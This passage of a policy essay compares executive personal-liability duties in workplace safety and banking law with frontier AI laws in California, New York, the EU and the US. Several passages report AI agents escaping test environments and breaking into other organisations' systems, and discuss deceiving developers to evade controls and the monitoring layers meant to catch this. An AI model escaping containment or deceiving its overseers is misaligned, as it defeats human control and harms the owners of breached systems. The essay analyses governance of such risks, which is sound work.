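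Both sides have a point about officers. A builder who owns a small firm can now see more easily which duty applies to which part of their work. Anderson Lloyd expects the change to matter for such owner-operators, but perhaps not much for directors of large organisations. Yet the anxiety had arisen in large organisations, and the Act leaves their chief executives with a new argument about what counts as a separate role.

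The Institute of Directors supported the bill's clause on people with two roles but wanted another for larger organisations whose boards are separate from daily management. Its paper *Health and Safety Amendment Bill* proposes making the board, "acting collectively", responsible for due diligence in governance. This would include setting expectations and priorities for safety and ensuring that the company had proper systems of oversight.

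This would describe a board's work better than a list written for both directors and chief executives. But directors often disagree, and each currently owes the duty personally. The Institute's clause would need to make clear what happens to a director who voted for more safety spending and lost, and whether a prosecutor would still have to prove each director's own failure, which WorkSafe could not do in the Whakaari case.

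In Parliament, Labour and the Greens opposed the bill mainly for other reasons. In their dissents from the committee's report, they objected to weaker protection for workers in small businesses, the treatment of psychological harm, and the rule that complying with another safety regime can count as complying with this one.

The Act may not survive in its present form. The committee had recommended that most of it start on 1 November 2026. Simpson Grierson says New Zealand First, a coalition partner that backed the bill with reservations, pushed the date back to April 2027, which left time after the November election to negotiate changes. Labour promised to repeal the Act if it won office, and New Zealand First said it wanted to revisit parts of the law whatever the result. A full repeal before April would leave officers under the 2015 wording, with its open list of steps and the High Court's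 interpretation in *Sarginson*.

Australia, by contrast, has been extending the duty. Victoria, the one state outside the model law, passed its own due diligence duty for officers on 28 July 2026, weeks after New Zealand narrowed its version. *Beefed-up officer due diligence included in Victoria's OHS overhaul* (Pill, Silvapulle and colleagues, 2026) reports that the duty will apply in every industry and to every kind of hazard, and will start by April 2028.

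## Whether personal liability changes what executives do

The officer duty is based on the assumption that executives will take more care over safety if they risk being convicted themselves. This is plausible, but good causal evidence is lacking. Prosecutors rarely charge officers, and almost never charge the leaders of large companies. New Zealand also introduced the duty together with much higher fines, a few years after setting up a new regulator, so it is very hard to measure the effect of the duty alone.

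### Which officers end up in court

Safe Work Australia's *National WHS Prosecutions data* lists 308 prosecutions under Australian safety laws in 2025, with an average penalty of A$147,985. Those figures cover companies and ordinary workers as well as officers. The database records only successful cases, so it cannot show how often defendants win.

Counts of officers alone are much smaller. *Australian Regulatory Trends 2019* (2019) found 20 completed and published prosecutions of officers in 2018. The largest fine was A$102,500, imposed on the director of a construction business in Western Australia, a state that had not yet adopted the model law.

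Queensland's specialist safety prosecutor decided to bring 81 new cases in the year to June 2025, according to the Office of the Work Health and Safety Prosecutor's *Annual Report 2024–2025* (2025). Of these, 55 were against companies and 26 against individuals. Fourteen of the individuals were workers, and only four were officers or site senior executives, who run mines. Defendants contested only seven of the 94 cases decided that year, and won three.

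The law firm Hesketh Henry wrote in *Health and Safety at Work Act two years on* that it knew of no prosecution of an officer in the first two years of New Zealand's 2015 Act. Prosecutions followed, but Gibson was the first officer of a large, complex organisation to be convicted. According to MinterEllisonRuddWatts' *Health and safety litigation*, earlier cases mostly involved small, closely held companies whose officers worked much closer to the danger.

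The Australian pattern looks similar, although the lawyers who follow these cases do not give an exact share for small firms. Downes and Jeha, in *Officer Prosecutions*, wrote after the 2024 acquittals that prosecutors using the model law had charged only sole directors and managing directors, never a non-executive. The project manager in *McKie* seems to be an exception, but the magistrate held that he was not an officer. A typical defendant is Housam Annous, the sole director of a small family plumbing business. Lander & Rogers, another law firm, describes his prosecution over a job on a roof.

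The likely reason is that small firms make easier cases. Their director often chose the equipment, gave the orders and knew the site, so prosecutors can easily show what he personally failed to do. But they could already charge many such directors under an older rule like Britain's section 37, which covers a director's neglect. Legislators created the positive duty largely for boards and executives further from the work, and prosecutors have rarely used it against them.

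This is unlikely to change soon in New Zealand. The minister told WorkSafe in June 2025 to focus on supporting businesses, and MinterEllisonRuddWatts' *Winds of change* (2026) predicts fewer safety prosecutions overall and no increase in prosecutions of officers, whatever the outcome of Gibson's appeal.

### Fines and prison terms

The fines are usually modest. Hesketh Henry's *Directors accountability for health and safety violations* describes an October 2021 case in which a New Zealand court fined a director named Parker NZ$35,000 for failing in his due diligence. The court had first indicated NZ$48,000 but reduced it because of his finances. The maximum fine for the charge prosecutors use most often is NZ$300,000.

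Courts do not always collect the fines they impose. The Sentencing Advisory Council's *Sentencing Occupational Health and Safety Offences in Victoria* (2024) tracked fines imposed from 2017 to mid-2021 and found that by July 2023 only 42% of individuals had paid in full, compared with 70% of companies. Victoria did not yet have the model officer duty, and its individual defendants included ordinary workers, but its experience suggests that offenders can lose less than the amount they are fined.

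Courts rarely imprison people for safety offences. Victorian courts sentenced 1,197 safety cases in the 16 years to June 2021 and sent one person to prison, for recklessly endangering someone at work. MBIE's *Work Health and Safety Reform* (2025), a briefing to the minister, found no prison sentences under New Zealand's 2015 Act. Murray Sarginson, the helicopter pilot whose case widened the officer duty, was convicted of reckless conduct, the most serious offence (Warren and Parkes, *Health and safety reform*, 2026), but did not go to prison.

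The same briefing mentions a managing director and a safety officer whom a New Zealand court did imprison in 2023, after toxic fumes left an apprentice with brain damage. Their crimes, under the general criminal law, were making false statements and perverting the course of justice after the accident.

Australian courts have been somewhat harsher. *The Safe Side*, a newsletter from the insurer Vero Liability, reports a prison term for a company director in Western Australia. In 2020 a Queensland court gave two directors of Brisbane Auto Recycling fully suspended ten-month prison sentences for reckless conduct after a reversing forklift killed a worker.

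Most of Australia also has a crime of industrial manslaughter, which covers causing a worker's death through gross negligence or recklessness. Dynamic Business reported in about 2024 that Tasmania was the only state without such an offence. In 2022 Jeffrey Owen, who ran a small motor repair business in Queensland, was sentenced to five years in prison for the crime, suspended after 18 months. A load had fallen from his forklift while he was operating it and killed a friend who was helping him. Because the crime requires a death, it encourages routine checking less than the due diligence duty does.

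### Why several states banned insurance for fines

A fine deters an executive less if an insurer pays it. Suppose a director risks a fine of A$100,000 for never checking the barriers in her warehouse. With insurance, she could replace that risk with a yearly premium that would be about the same whether or not she checked them.

Marie Boland, who reviewed the model work health and safety laws for Safe Work Australia, recommended in 2019 that legislators make insurance against penalties under those laws an offence. According to King & Wood Mallesons' *NEXT*, she reasoned that insurance weakens a penalty's deterrent effect. Norton Rose Fulbright's *Prohibition of insurance and indemnities for WHS penalties* adds that this was a particular concern with officers, because the model laws had introduced the officers' duty as a core means of improving corporate safety.

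New South Wales was the first state to ban insurance against work health and safety fines. Since June 2020 it has penalised anyone who provides, buys or benefits from such cover, according to Toemoe, Tsang and Parletta's *NSW work health and safety insurance amendments*. Queensland's ban extends to "other arrangements", according to WorkSafe Queensland's *Prohibition on insurance covering work health and safety penalties*, so a company cannot avoid it by promising to pay its director's fine. A table in Berkley Insurance Australia's *Prohibition on insuring WHS fines and penalties* (2025) also lists bans in Victoria, Western Australia and the Australian Capital Territory, but none yet in South Australia or Tasmania.

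Officers can still insure their legal costs. Boland thought they should be able to, and it would be unfair to make a person face a criminal trial without a lawyer. But defending a contested case could easily cost more than a fine like Parker's, so insurance may cover much of the financial loss. A wealthy executive would probably worry more about the conviction, the publicity and the months of preparing for trial, which insurance can't cover.

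Because the states' bans started on different dates, researchers could test the theory by comparing safety spending or injuries before and after each ban with the trend in states that had none. But the effect might be too small to detect when a state charges only a handful of officers a year.

### What injury figures can and cannot show

Personal duties have not produced an obvious fall in deaths. In New Zealand, the workplace relations minister told BusinessDesk that the rate of fatal injuries in late 2020 was 30% below its 2012 baseline but had been flat since 2014–16. Most of the improvement therefore came before or around 2016, when the officer duty took effect.

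Lill (2024), in *Comparing health and safety sentencing in NZ to abroad*, concludes that the higher penalties in the 2015 Act did not bring the reduction in serious injuries that the government intended. His review of WorkSafe sentencing decisions from 2019 to 2023 suggests one reason. Judges reduced the fine in about a third of cases because the defendant could not afford it, but he found no case under the Act in which they raised it because the defendant was rich. Lill, who once acted for Ports of Auckland, argues that large companies can treat such fines as a cost of doing business. His argument is about company fines and might even favour personal liability, since a company cannot pass a director's criminal record on to its customers.

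The Institute of Directors' 2024 guide, which Russell McVeagh summarises, also notes a lack of progress since the Act and calls for a new approach. Australia has had the duty for longer, and a headline in Safety Solutions' *Victoria in 2025* reports 222 worker deaths in Australia in 2025, the most since 2012. This count is not adjusted for the size of the workforce or the mix of industries.

These figures can't show whether the duty works. Deaths might have risen without it, and a flat total could hide improvement in large companies and decline in small ones. Between 2013 and 2016, New Zealand also created WorkSafe, replaced the old Act and raised maximum fines sixfold. Work on Whakaari took up about 40% of WorkSafe's inspectors in 2019–20, and the agency's investigations fell from 358 in 2016 to 133 in 2020. A study of officers would have to separate the effects of their new duty from those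 of these other changes.

There are better studies of enforcement against companies. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 workplaces that California had randomly chosen and inspected with 409 similar ones that had been eligible but not chosen, and found that inspections cut injuries by 9.4%. Because the selection was random, some other difference between the groups is unlikely to explain the result.

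Publicity also seems to improve compliance. In *Regulation by Shame* (2020), Matthew Johnson studied the American safety regulator's practice of issuing a press release when a penalty exceeded a set amount. He compared cases just above and just below that amount, and estimated that one press release improved compliance at other local workplaces about as much as 210 inspections would have.

The trial of a well-known chief executive attracts more press than most company fines, so it might also deter other executives. But Johnson studied penalties on companies, and an executive could respond to a colleague's conviction by hiring a lawyer instead of checking that cranes are safe. His results make it more credible that prosecuting officers deters others, though they don't show how large the effect is.

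Weaker evidence suggests that the duty gets boards' attention. High-profile New Zealand directors resigned over it before anyone had been charged, according to Hesketh Henry, and one employer told MBIE that directors' culpability encourages them to be attentive. After Gibson's conviction, the Business Leaders' Health and Safety Forum sent its more than 430 members a plan for reviewing their main risks, according to its chief executive in *How the District Court has applied the principles of due diligence* (Barton, 2025). However, resignations do not in themselves make anyone safer, and Barton does not report how many members carried out the plan.

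### Britain's regime for senior bankers

Britain has tried personal accountability on a larger scale in finance. After the banking crisis of 2007–08, a parliamentary commission complained that senior executives sheltered behind an "accountability firewall". The law firm Shepherd and Wedderburn explains that decisions passed through committees and overlapping reporting lines, which made it hard for regulators to pinpoint who was responsible for a breach. *Is the Senior Managers and Certification Regime Changing Banking for Good?* (Hickman, 2022) describes the regime that followed in 2016 as a shift from collective responsibility towards individual accountability.

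Under the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, a regulator must approve each senior manager, and each has a written statement of their responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule in a manager's area, the regulator can act against that manager for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it. Parliament first intended to make managers prove they had taken such steps, much as New South Wales once did with directors, but it dropped this requirement before it took effect. PA Consulting's *Individual Accountability Regimes*, a comparison written for the Swiss finance ministry, describes the regime's other two parts. Firms must certify staff whose work could create material risks, and basic conduct rules apply to all employees.

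The regime settles who is responsible for what before anything goes wrong, whereas safety prosecutors enforcing the officer duty have to work this out afterwards. Its usual sanctions are civil fines and bans from the industry, so a regulator does not need to prove a crime, as those prosecutors do.

Even so, regulators have fined few senior managers under it. In 2018 they fined Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, about £642,000 for trying to identify a whistleblower, but that case concerned his own conduct rather than how he supervised others.

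The case of Carlos Abarca, the former chief information officer of TSB, is a closer parallel to the officer duty. In 2018 the bank moved its customers to a new computer system, and many lost access to their accounts. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority fined Abarca £81,620 because he had not taken reasonable steps to ensure that TSB properly supervised the supplier running the system. Among other things, he had not obtained enough assurance that the supplier was ready. Obtaining that assurance resembles the verification step in the officer duty, and Abarca had to get it from a separate company under contract.

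Most evaluations of the regime survey the people it covers. UK Finance, the industry's trade association, surveyed 60 senior managers at 25 institutions. According to Mondaq's *Banks are now less likely to take risks*, the survey found that banks had become more cautious about risk and that senior managers took their own responsibility more seriously, with less evidence of change among other staff. Most firms surveyed for the Prudential Regulation Authority's own 2020 evaluation also thought the regime had improved behaviour.

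Academic interviewers heard more mixed views. Some interviewees quoted on the Oxford Law Blogs (2024) praised more conscientious and more clearly documented decisions. Others described managers who "lawyer up" or avoid risk to protect themselves. In the *Journal of Banking Regulation*, *The Senior Managers and Certification Regime in UK practice and global context* (2025) reports concerns about slow approvals, references and recruitment. It also finds that the lack of frequent enforcement appears to matter little, except as a signal.

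That last finding suggests that naming people and defining their jobs can change behaviour without many fines, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to copy the model. But bankers have good reasons to tell researchers that their behaviour has improved. Britain also tightened capital rules and imposed large fines on banks after the crisis, and interviews cannot separate the effects of those measures from that of personal accountability. Bank supervisors are also in regular contact with the firms they regulate, while inspectors rarely visit most workplaces.

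In July 2025 the Treasury and the regulators proposed to make the regime cheaper to run. The Treasury most wanted to cut the certification rules, which cover large numbers of less senior staff. It proposed taking them out of statute so that regulators could replace them with lighter ones, but keeping the named responsibilities of senior managers.

### Does the law pick scapegoats?

A serious accident in a large company usually has many causes, and critics object that prosecutors blame one person for all of them. Many people besides Gibson had some part in how the port managed its cranes.

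In principle, the duty deals with this by holding each officer liable only for what that officer failed to do. The acquittals suggest that courts respect this limit. Mitchell Doble was the sole director of a transport company with eight depots. A forklift badly injured a driver at one of them. Downes and Jeha report that the judge acquitted Doble partly because the charge never explained what he should have done differently. The evidence also showed that he visited the depots and regularly helped to resolve safety problems.

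In *Guilfoyle v Walshaw*, a zipline cable failed and killed a customer almost six months after Walshaw stopped being a director. The prosecution said she should have made sure a qualified rigger or engineer installed the cables. She had relied on a worker to see that the company complied, and the magistrate found no evidence that her trust in him was misplaced.

These rulings protect individuals from taking the blame for a whole company, but they also make the leaders of large firms harder to convict, because they rely on others for nearly everything. Downes and Jeha worry that courts are starting to let officers delegate a duty that the law says they cannot delegate. On this evidence, the unfairness lies more in which guilty executives prosecutors pursue than in convictions of innocent ones. The owner of a small firm is easy to prosecute. Downes and Jeha know of no investigation of an officer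 that began before an accident, so a director who never checks anything will probably not hear from the regulator unless someone gets hurt.

The people below the executives may also have more reason to complain. In 2024–25, Queensland's prosecutor decided to charge 14 workers, more than three times the number of officers and site senior executives. One worker told MBIE that the threat of prosecuting directors leads to efforts to shift liability onto workers. This is only one comment, but the temptation is real, because an executive who fears a charge can have everyone sign a form accepting responsibility for their own safety instead of making the workplace safer.

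The British regime offers a partial remedy for scapegoating. If a company has recorded in advance that one executive is in charge of a risk, it is harder to blame whoever happened to be on shift. But the record could also create a scapegoat if the company gives an executive responsibility without enough budget or authority, so a regulator would need to check that these match the responsibility.

### Safety or paperwork?

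The other common objection is that frightened executives produce documents instead of making work safer. MBIE made this argument for New Zealand's reform, saying that uncertainty about the officer duty was driving "risk aversion and excessive compliance", including paperwork. MBIE's *Work Health and Safety Reform* (2025), which predates the briefing of the same title on penalties, adds that some directors thought they had to get involved in day-to-day management.

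The evidence for this was thin. Fewer than 20 of the nearly 500 written submissions mentioned directors, and some of those supported the duty. The Otago Daily Times' *Warning safety reforms risk another Pike River* reports that officials who reviewed the ministry's case questioned whether hard evidence showed that over-compliance or unclear guidance was a root cause of safety risks. MBIE's briefing on penalties traced the "climate of fear" mainly to how WorkSafe enforced the law and its reluctance to give clear guidance, rather than to the penalties themselves. If that is right, better guidance might reduce the paperwork without changing the duty.

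Still, the objection is too plausible to dismiss. Barton, whose forum wants executives to take the duty seriously, hears that some boards do excellent work while others go out in groups on a "patsy, tick-box" visit. The bankers who described protecting themselves from blame were responding to a similar duty in a different industry.

Paperwork alone is a poor defence, because an officer must also verify that people follow it. A well-advised executive therefore has a reason to find out what staff do in practice. This only helps if executives believe that a court will look beyond the documents, and many have had little reason to consider whether it would, because so few senior people have been tried.

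Some records are useful. Good minutes might have resolved the case against the Whakaari directors sooner, whether for or against them. A note that a director asked why crews were ignoring an exclusion zone, with the answer and the date of the next check, helps both the company and a court much more than a signed form saying that everyone has read the safety manual.

Narrowing the duty can create paperwork as well. Warren and Parkes advise owner-operators in New Zealand to document when they are acting as an officer and when as a worker, because the reform treats the two roles differently. A builder who used to worry about how far his duty extended may now record whether he entered a trench as an officer or as a worker.

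## The company duty that an AI officer duty would depend on

An officer must make sure the company meets its safety duties, so the officer's duty can be no more demanding than the company's. Ports of Auckland had to keep people safe so far as was reasonably practicable. If the law had only required the port to publish its rules for working near cranes, Gibson could have met his duty by checking the website. If it had required the port to follow its published rules, he would have needed to know what crews did at night, but the port could have made compliance easy by publishing weak rules.

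California and New York mostly require frontier labs to publish safety rules and follow them. The European Union also requires labs to reduce risk. The table compares these three laws with the voluntary framework that the US federal government set up in June 2026. None of the four makes an executive personally liable.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act | US: federal framework |
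|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Main duty on the lab** | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Assess and reduce systemic risks | None |
| **Enforcer** | Attorney General | Attorney General and Department of Financial Services | European Commission | None |
| **Maximum penalty** | US$1 million per violation | US$1 million, then US$3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None |
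| **Enforceable from** | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2026 | Not enforceable |

There has been little time to enforce these laws, so there is not much enforcement to judge them by. By December 2026, California's law had been in force for eleven months, and the Commission had held its powers for four months.

### California's SB 53

California was the first state to require standardised safety disclosures from developers of frontier models, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The duties, set out in the State of California's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), apply to companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. A lab that reaches the same capability with less computing has no duties under the Act, though a state department must advise by January 2027 on whether to update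 the definition.

The Act places its heaviest duties on large developers, defined as those that, together with their affiliates, earned more than $500 million in the previous year. A large developer must publish a framework covering ten subjects, including how it decides that a model has dangerous capabilities, uses outside assessors, protects the model from theft and manages risks from internal use. The Act does not set a standard for any of these. A developer could set its danger threshold very high and still comply, as long as it published the threshold and kept to it.

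A large developer that breaks its own framework breaks the law. But it can change the framework, and has 30 days after a material change to publish the new version and its reasons. A developer that expects to miss a commitment can therefore drop the commitment first.

The legislature seems to have known that this duty was limited. It wrote in the Act's opening findings that safety "will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care", but no section of the Act requires due care.

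The Act also covers only very large harms. A "catastrophic risk" is a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident, so a chatbot that contributed to one user's death would not qualify. The model must also have helped someone make a weapon of mass destruction, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped its developer's or user's control.

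Labs must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If the incident threatens imminent death or serious injury, they must also report it to a suitable authority within 24 hours. The definition of such an incident is narrow too. Nobody is known to have been hurt when OpenAI's agents escaped a test in July 2026 and broke into other companies' systems. The escape was therefore probably reportable only if the agents had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls, the deception occurred outside a test designed to provoke it, and the agents had materially increased the risk of a catastrophe.

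Only the Attorney General can seek a penalty, and only against a large developer. Smaller frontier developers must also publish reports on their models and disclose critical incidents, but the penalty clause does not cover them. For a company that barely counts as large, the maximum penalty for one violation is about 0.2% of its annual revenue.

SB 53 mentions officers and directors in one place. Large developers must give the employees who handle catastrophic risks a way to raise concerns anonymously, and must report those concerns and the company's responses to officers and directors at least once a quarter, except to anyone the employee has accused. The directors don't have to act on these reports. If California had an officer duty, though, the reports would be useful to a prosecutor, because a chief executive who had received three of them about the same faulty safeguard could hardly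 claim not to have known about it.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York legislators originally wanted something closer to a general safety duty. The bill they passed in June 2025 would have barred a large developer from releasing a model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December on condition that legislators amend it. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected to "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". The duties that the 1974 Act places on British employers are open to the same objection.

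The final version, which Hochul signed in March 2026, follows California's law closely and drops the prohibition on unreasonable risk. Large developers will have to implement, publish and follow a framework from 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Davis Polk. Penalties are a little higher than California's. According to Hochul's announcement of the deal, labs must report a safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California.

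New York may still end up with the stricter law because it is creating a regulator. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026) describes a new office with rulemaking power inside the state department that already supervises banks and insurers. The office could write more specific requirements as it learns how labs work.

The federal government may override both states' laws. In December 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstructed a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The law firm Pillsbury reports that a bipartisan draft bill from June 2026 would temporarily suspend some state AI laws.

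### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's law comes closest to a duty to keep risk acceptably low. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, roughly the risk of serious harm across society, if training it took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The provider must then evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against theft. A lab that published an honest account of a badly controlled risk might satisfy California's SB 53, but it would not meet the EU's duty to mitigate that risk.

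These rules have applied to new models since August 2025. The *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) from artificialintelligenceact.eu explains that the European Commission could not demand information, obtain access to models or order recalls until 2 August 2026. The fines can also be much larger than California's. A company with worldwide turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of €600 million.

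The Act does not specify how much mitigation is enough. It leaves that mostly to the Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted for the Commission. The chairs of the Code's safety chapter call the Code a voluntary tool in a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, and companies may show in other ways that they comply with the Act. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, regards the safety chapter as a minimum standard that may influence expectations outside Europe.

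A company that follows the Code must decide whether a model's systemic risks are acceptable before it goes ahead with developing, releasing or using the model. The company sets the criteria itself, as it would in a Californian framework, but it must justify them, and the Commission can question the justification.

The Code also covers who inside the company is responsible for systemic risk. Companies assign four jobs: overseeing the risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its owners, and giving assurance that the whole process works. The *Example Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a template that the evaluation group METR based mainly on the Code, has separate headings for defining responsibilities, allocating resources and promoting a healthy risk culture.

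Under one arrangement that the Code accepts, a board committee is responsible for oversight. The executives who run research and products are responsible for the risks their work creates. Another senior executive, with no responsibility for that work, supports and monitors them, and internal or outside auditors report to the board on whether the process is adequate. The company must also give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power to do their jobs.

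Much of this would be familiar to an Australian officer, and it resembles the statements of responsibilities that senior British bankers must have. But under the AI Act, the Commission fines the provider, and there is no personal penalty for a head of research who ignores a risk the company assigned to them.

### Voluntary commitments in Washington

The federal government has chosen cooperation instead of duties. Trump's executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (Executive Office of the President, 2026), gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for models with advanced hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using classified tests. Developers can give the government access for up to 30 days before they release a model to other trusted partners. The order rules out using its section on the framework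 to require a licence or clearance for new models.

In practice the government has been less restrained, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the result a de facto licensing system. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which came back on 1 July. By mid-October the government still had not published the framework, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered. This gives officials a good deal of power over a release without setting a standard for executives to meet.

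Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, argues that the order built the scaffolding of a workable regime and then failed to make it compulsory. The same could be said of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and leaders of six companies signed on 29 September. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it, the accord calls for four layers of control:

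- Staff monitor what models can do, and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release.
- An internal team checks that the controls work and that someone fixes the problems it finds.
- An outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and ensures that the company fixes the problems.

This is very close to the verification step of the officer duty, and the accord's signatories included Sundar Pichai, Dario Amodei and Mark Zuckerberg, who would all be officers under Australian law. But the accord creates no legal requirement. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the terms similarly. The Robens Committee also trusted companies to do most of the work, but it wanted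 inspectors and a criminal offence for those that didn't.

### Does workplace safety law already cover labs?

Australian and New Zealand workplace safety law protects other people as well as workers. Under section 19 of the Australian model Act, a business must ensure, so far as is reasonably practicable, that its work does not put anyone else's health and safety at risk. Section 36 of New Zealand's Act and section 3 of Britain's 1974 Act impose equivalent duties. Legislators were presumably thinking of people such as pedestrians walking under scaffolding, but they did not limit the duty to people near the workplace.

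Training and releasing a model is work that a lab does as part of its business. If a model helped someone make a poison, a prosecutor could argue that the lab's work had put the victims at risk. The Australian Act defines health to include psychological health, so a prosecutor might try a similar argument about a chatbot that encouraged a user to harm himself. These arguments rest on the wording of the Acts, and no safety regulator appears to have tested them against a frontier lab.

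If it succeeded, the officer duty would follow without any new legislation, whatever the business makes.

The biggest obstacle is location. The leading American labs do most of their research and make most of their release decisions in the United States, so an Australian prosecutor would have to show that enough of the relevant work fell within Australian law. David Ritchie's case shows that an executive can live abroad and still be convicted, but the explosion in that case happened at a yard in New South Wales. The case would be much weaker against a lab with only a sales office in Sydney.

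The prosecutor would also have to account for the poisoner's crime, which came between the lab's work and the deaths. These Acts protect people from injury and illness, so they would not cover an AI agent that broke into a company's servers and stole its data unless it also put somebody's health at risk, for example by shutting down a hospital's systems.

Safety law also puts duties on those who supply workplaces with equipment. In Australia, businesses that design, manufacture, import or supply "plant", which includes machinery, tools and their components, must ensure, so far as is reasonably practicable, that it is safe for its intended use. They have to test it and pass on what users need to know.

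Suppose the warehouse company buys forklifts that an AI model steers. The manufacturer has to test them. If the lab that built the model designed it for forklifts and installed it in each machine, the lab might well have designed a component. If the manufacturer instead sends camera images over the internet to a general-purpose model, it is hard to call the model a component, and the lab may not know that anyone is using it to drive forklifts. The supplier's duty depends on an intended use, and labs sell general-purpose models partly because the models have no specific intended use.

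New South Wales has gone further than other states by mentioning AI by name. The NSW Parliament's *Work Health and Safety Amendment (Digital Work Systems) Bill 2026* defines a "digital work system" as an algorithm, artificial intelligence, automation or online platform. A business must ensure, so far as is reasonably practicable, that its use of such systems does not put workers at risk. According to OHS Reps' *NSW PASSES DIGITAL WORK SYSTEMS ACT 2026*, this includes how a system allocates work. A warehouse could breach the duty by letting software set picking targets that workers could meet only by running between forklifts.

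The amendment became law in February 2026, but most of it had not taken effect by April, according to SafeWork NSW. The law firm Mallesons says most of the changes cannot take effect until at least a month after the regulator issues guidelines on the powers of union officials and others with entry permits.

Even when fully in force, the amendment will do little to regulate frontier labs, because it puts the duty on the business that uses the system, for the benefit of workers. The warehouse company and its officers will have to understand the software they bought. The lab behind the software will owe this duty only as an employer that uses such systems itself.

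### The duties Amodei and Burnham want

On 30 November 2026 Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an outline of possible federal legislation. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, bases it on five principles:

- Labs would have to assess the risks of their models.
- Outsiders would test the models and audit the lab.
- Evaluators would work inside each lab with access like an employee's.
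- Speed limits would prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops its own successors. A lab might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.
- The government would be able to block risky training, as part of pacing the frontier as a whole.

This would be much stronger than SB 53. Embedded evaluators would see how work is actually done better than almost any factory inspector, because they would be there every day. The power to block training resembles the stop-work power that the Robens Committee wanted for inspectors. Anthropic has already begun working with embedded evaluators voluntarily.

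How much the outline would require depends on details that a bill would have to settle. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that in June Amodei had asked for mandatory testing on cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research. A confidential Anthropic draft that reached the press in October was more limited. Under it, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026), the government could block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. California uses almost exactly the same figures to define a catastrophic risk.

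None of the five principles is about the personal responsibility of executives. Amodei argues that AI developers and the societies that regulate them largely determine how dangerous AI becomes. He uses this to support duties on companies, though it would be a good argument for an officer duty.

Congress may be more receptive from January, when Democrats take control of both houses. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that Democratic leaders want to legislate but that the White House may not welcome this.

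On the same day, Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, announced that he would seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four guardrails. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and quick to report incidents. Independent experts should be able to check that developers are managing the risks. The public should be able to trust that AI is a force for good and out of the hands of bad actors.

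The first and last of these are about results, which makes them more ambitious than a duty to publish, but they are still political aims. The AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, is to publish details of proposed international standards. Governments would then have to agree on them, and probably pass laws, before any lab had to meet them. For now, Burnham is asking companies to be transparent and offering to test their models.

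### What a general duty would add

Nobody appears to have drafted a Robens-style duty specifically for frontier labs. Such a duty could require a lab to ensure, so far as is reasonably practicable, that developing, testing, using and releasing its models does not put people at risk. Its drafters would have to decide whether it should also protect property and computer systems, since an intrusion like those of July 2026 may not injure anyone.

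If a general duty did cover computer systems, it would change the questions a regulator asked about the July incident. Under SB 53, the Attorney General would check whether OpenAI's framework made a promise about sealing test environments, and then whether the company broke it. Under a general duty, the regulator would ask whether OpenAI could reasonably have sealed the environment better, whatever its framework said. Cutting a test off from the internet is often a small burden compared with the damage an escaped agent could do. A lab might reply that some tests need a live connection, and the argument would then be about monitoring and how quickly staff could stop the test.

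The duty would also become stricter without amendment as labs learned more, because what is reasonably practicable depends partly on what a company knows or ought to know about a hazard. Before July, a lab might have argued that nobody expected an agent to get out of a well-built test environment. By the end of September, Anthropic had reported four cases of its models entering other organisations' systems, and Meta had disclosed an incident too, as Mascellino notes. By then, a lab would have had a poor excuse for not having checked its own environments.

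The standard is harder to apply to rare catastrophes. Suppose a lab thinks there is one chance in 1,000 that a model will help someone carry out an attack that kills 10,000 people, an expected loss of ten lives. A new safeguard that halved the chance would save five lives on average. If the regulator values each life at $10 million, the safeguard is worth $50 million. Under the gross disproportion rule, the lab would have to adopt it even if it cost more than that, perhaps up to $150 million if the regulator multiplied the benefit by three.

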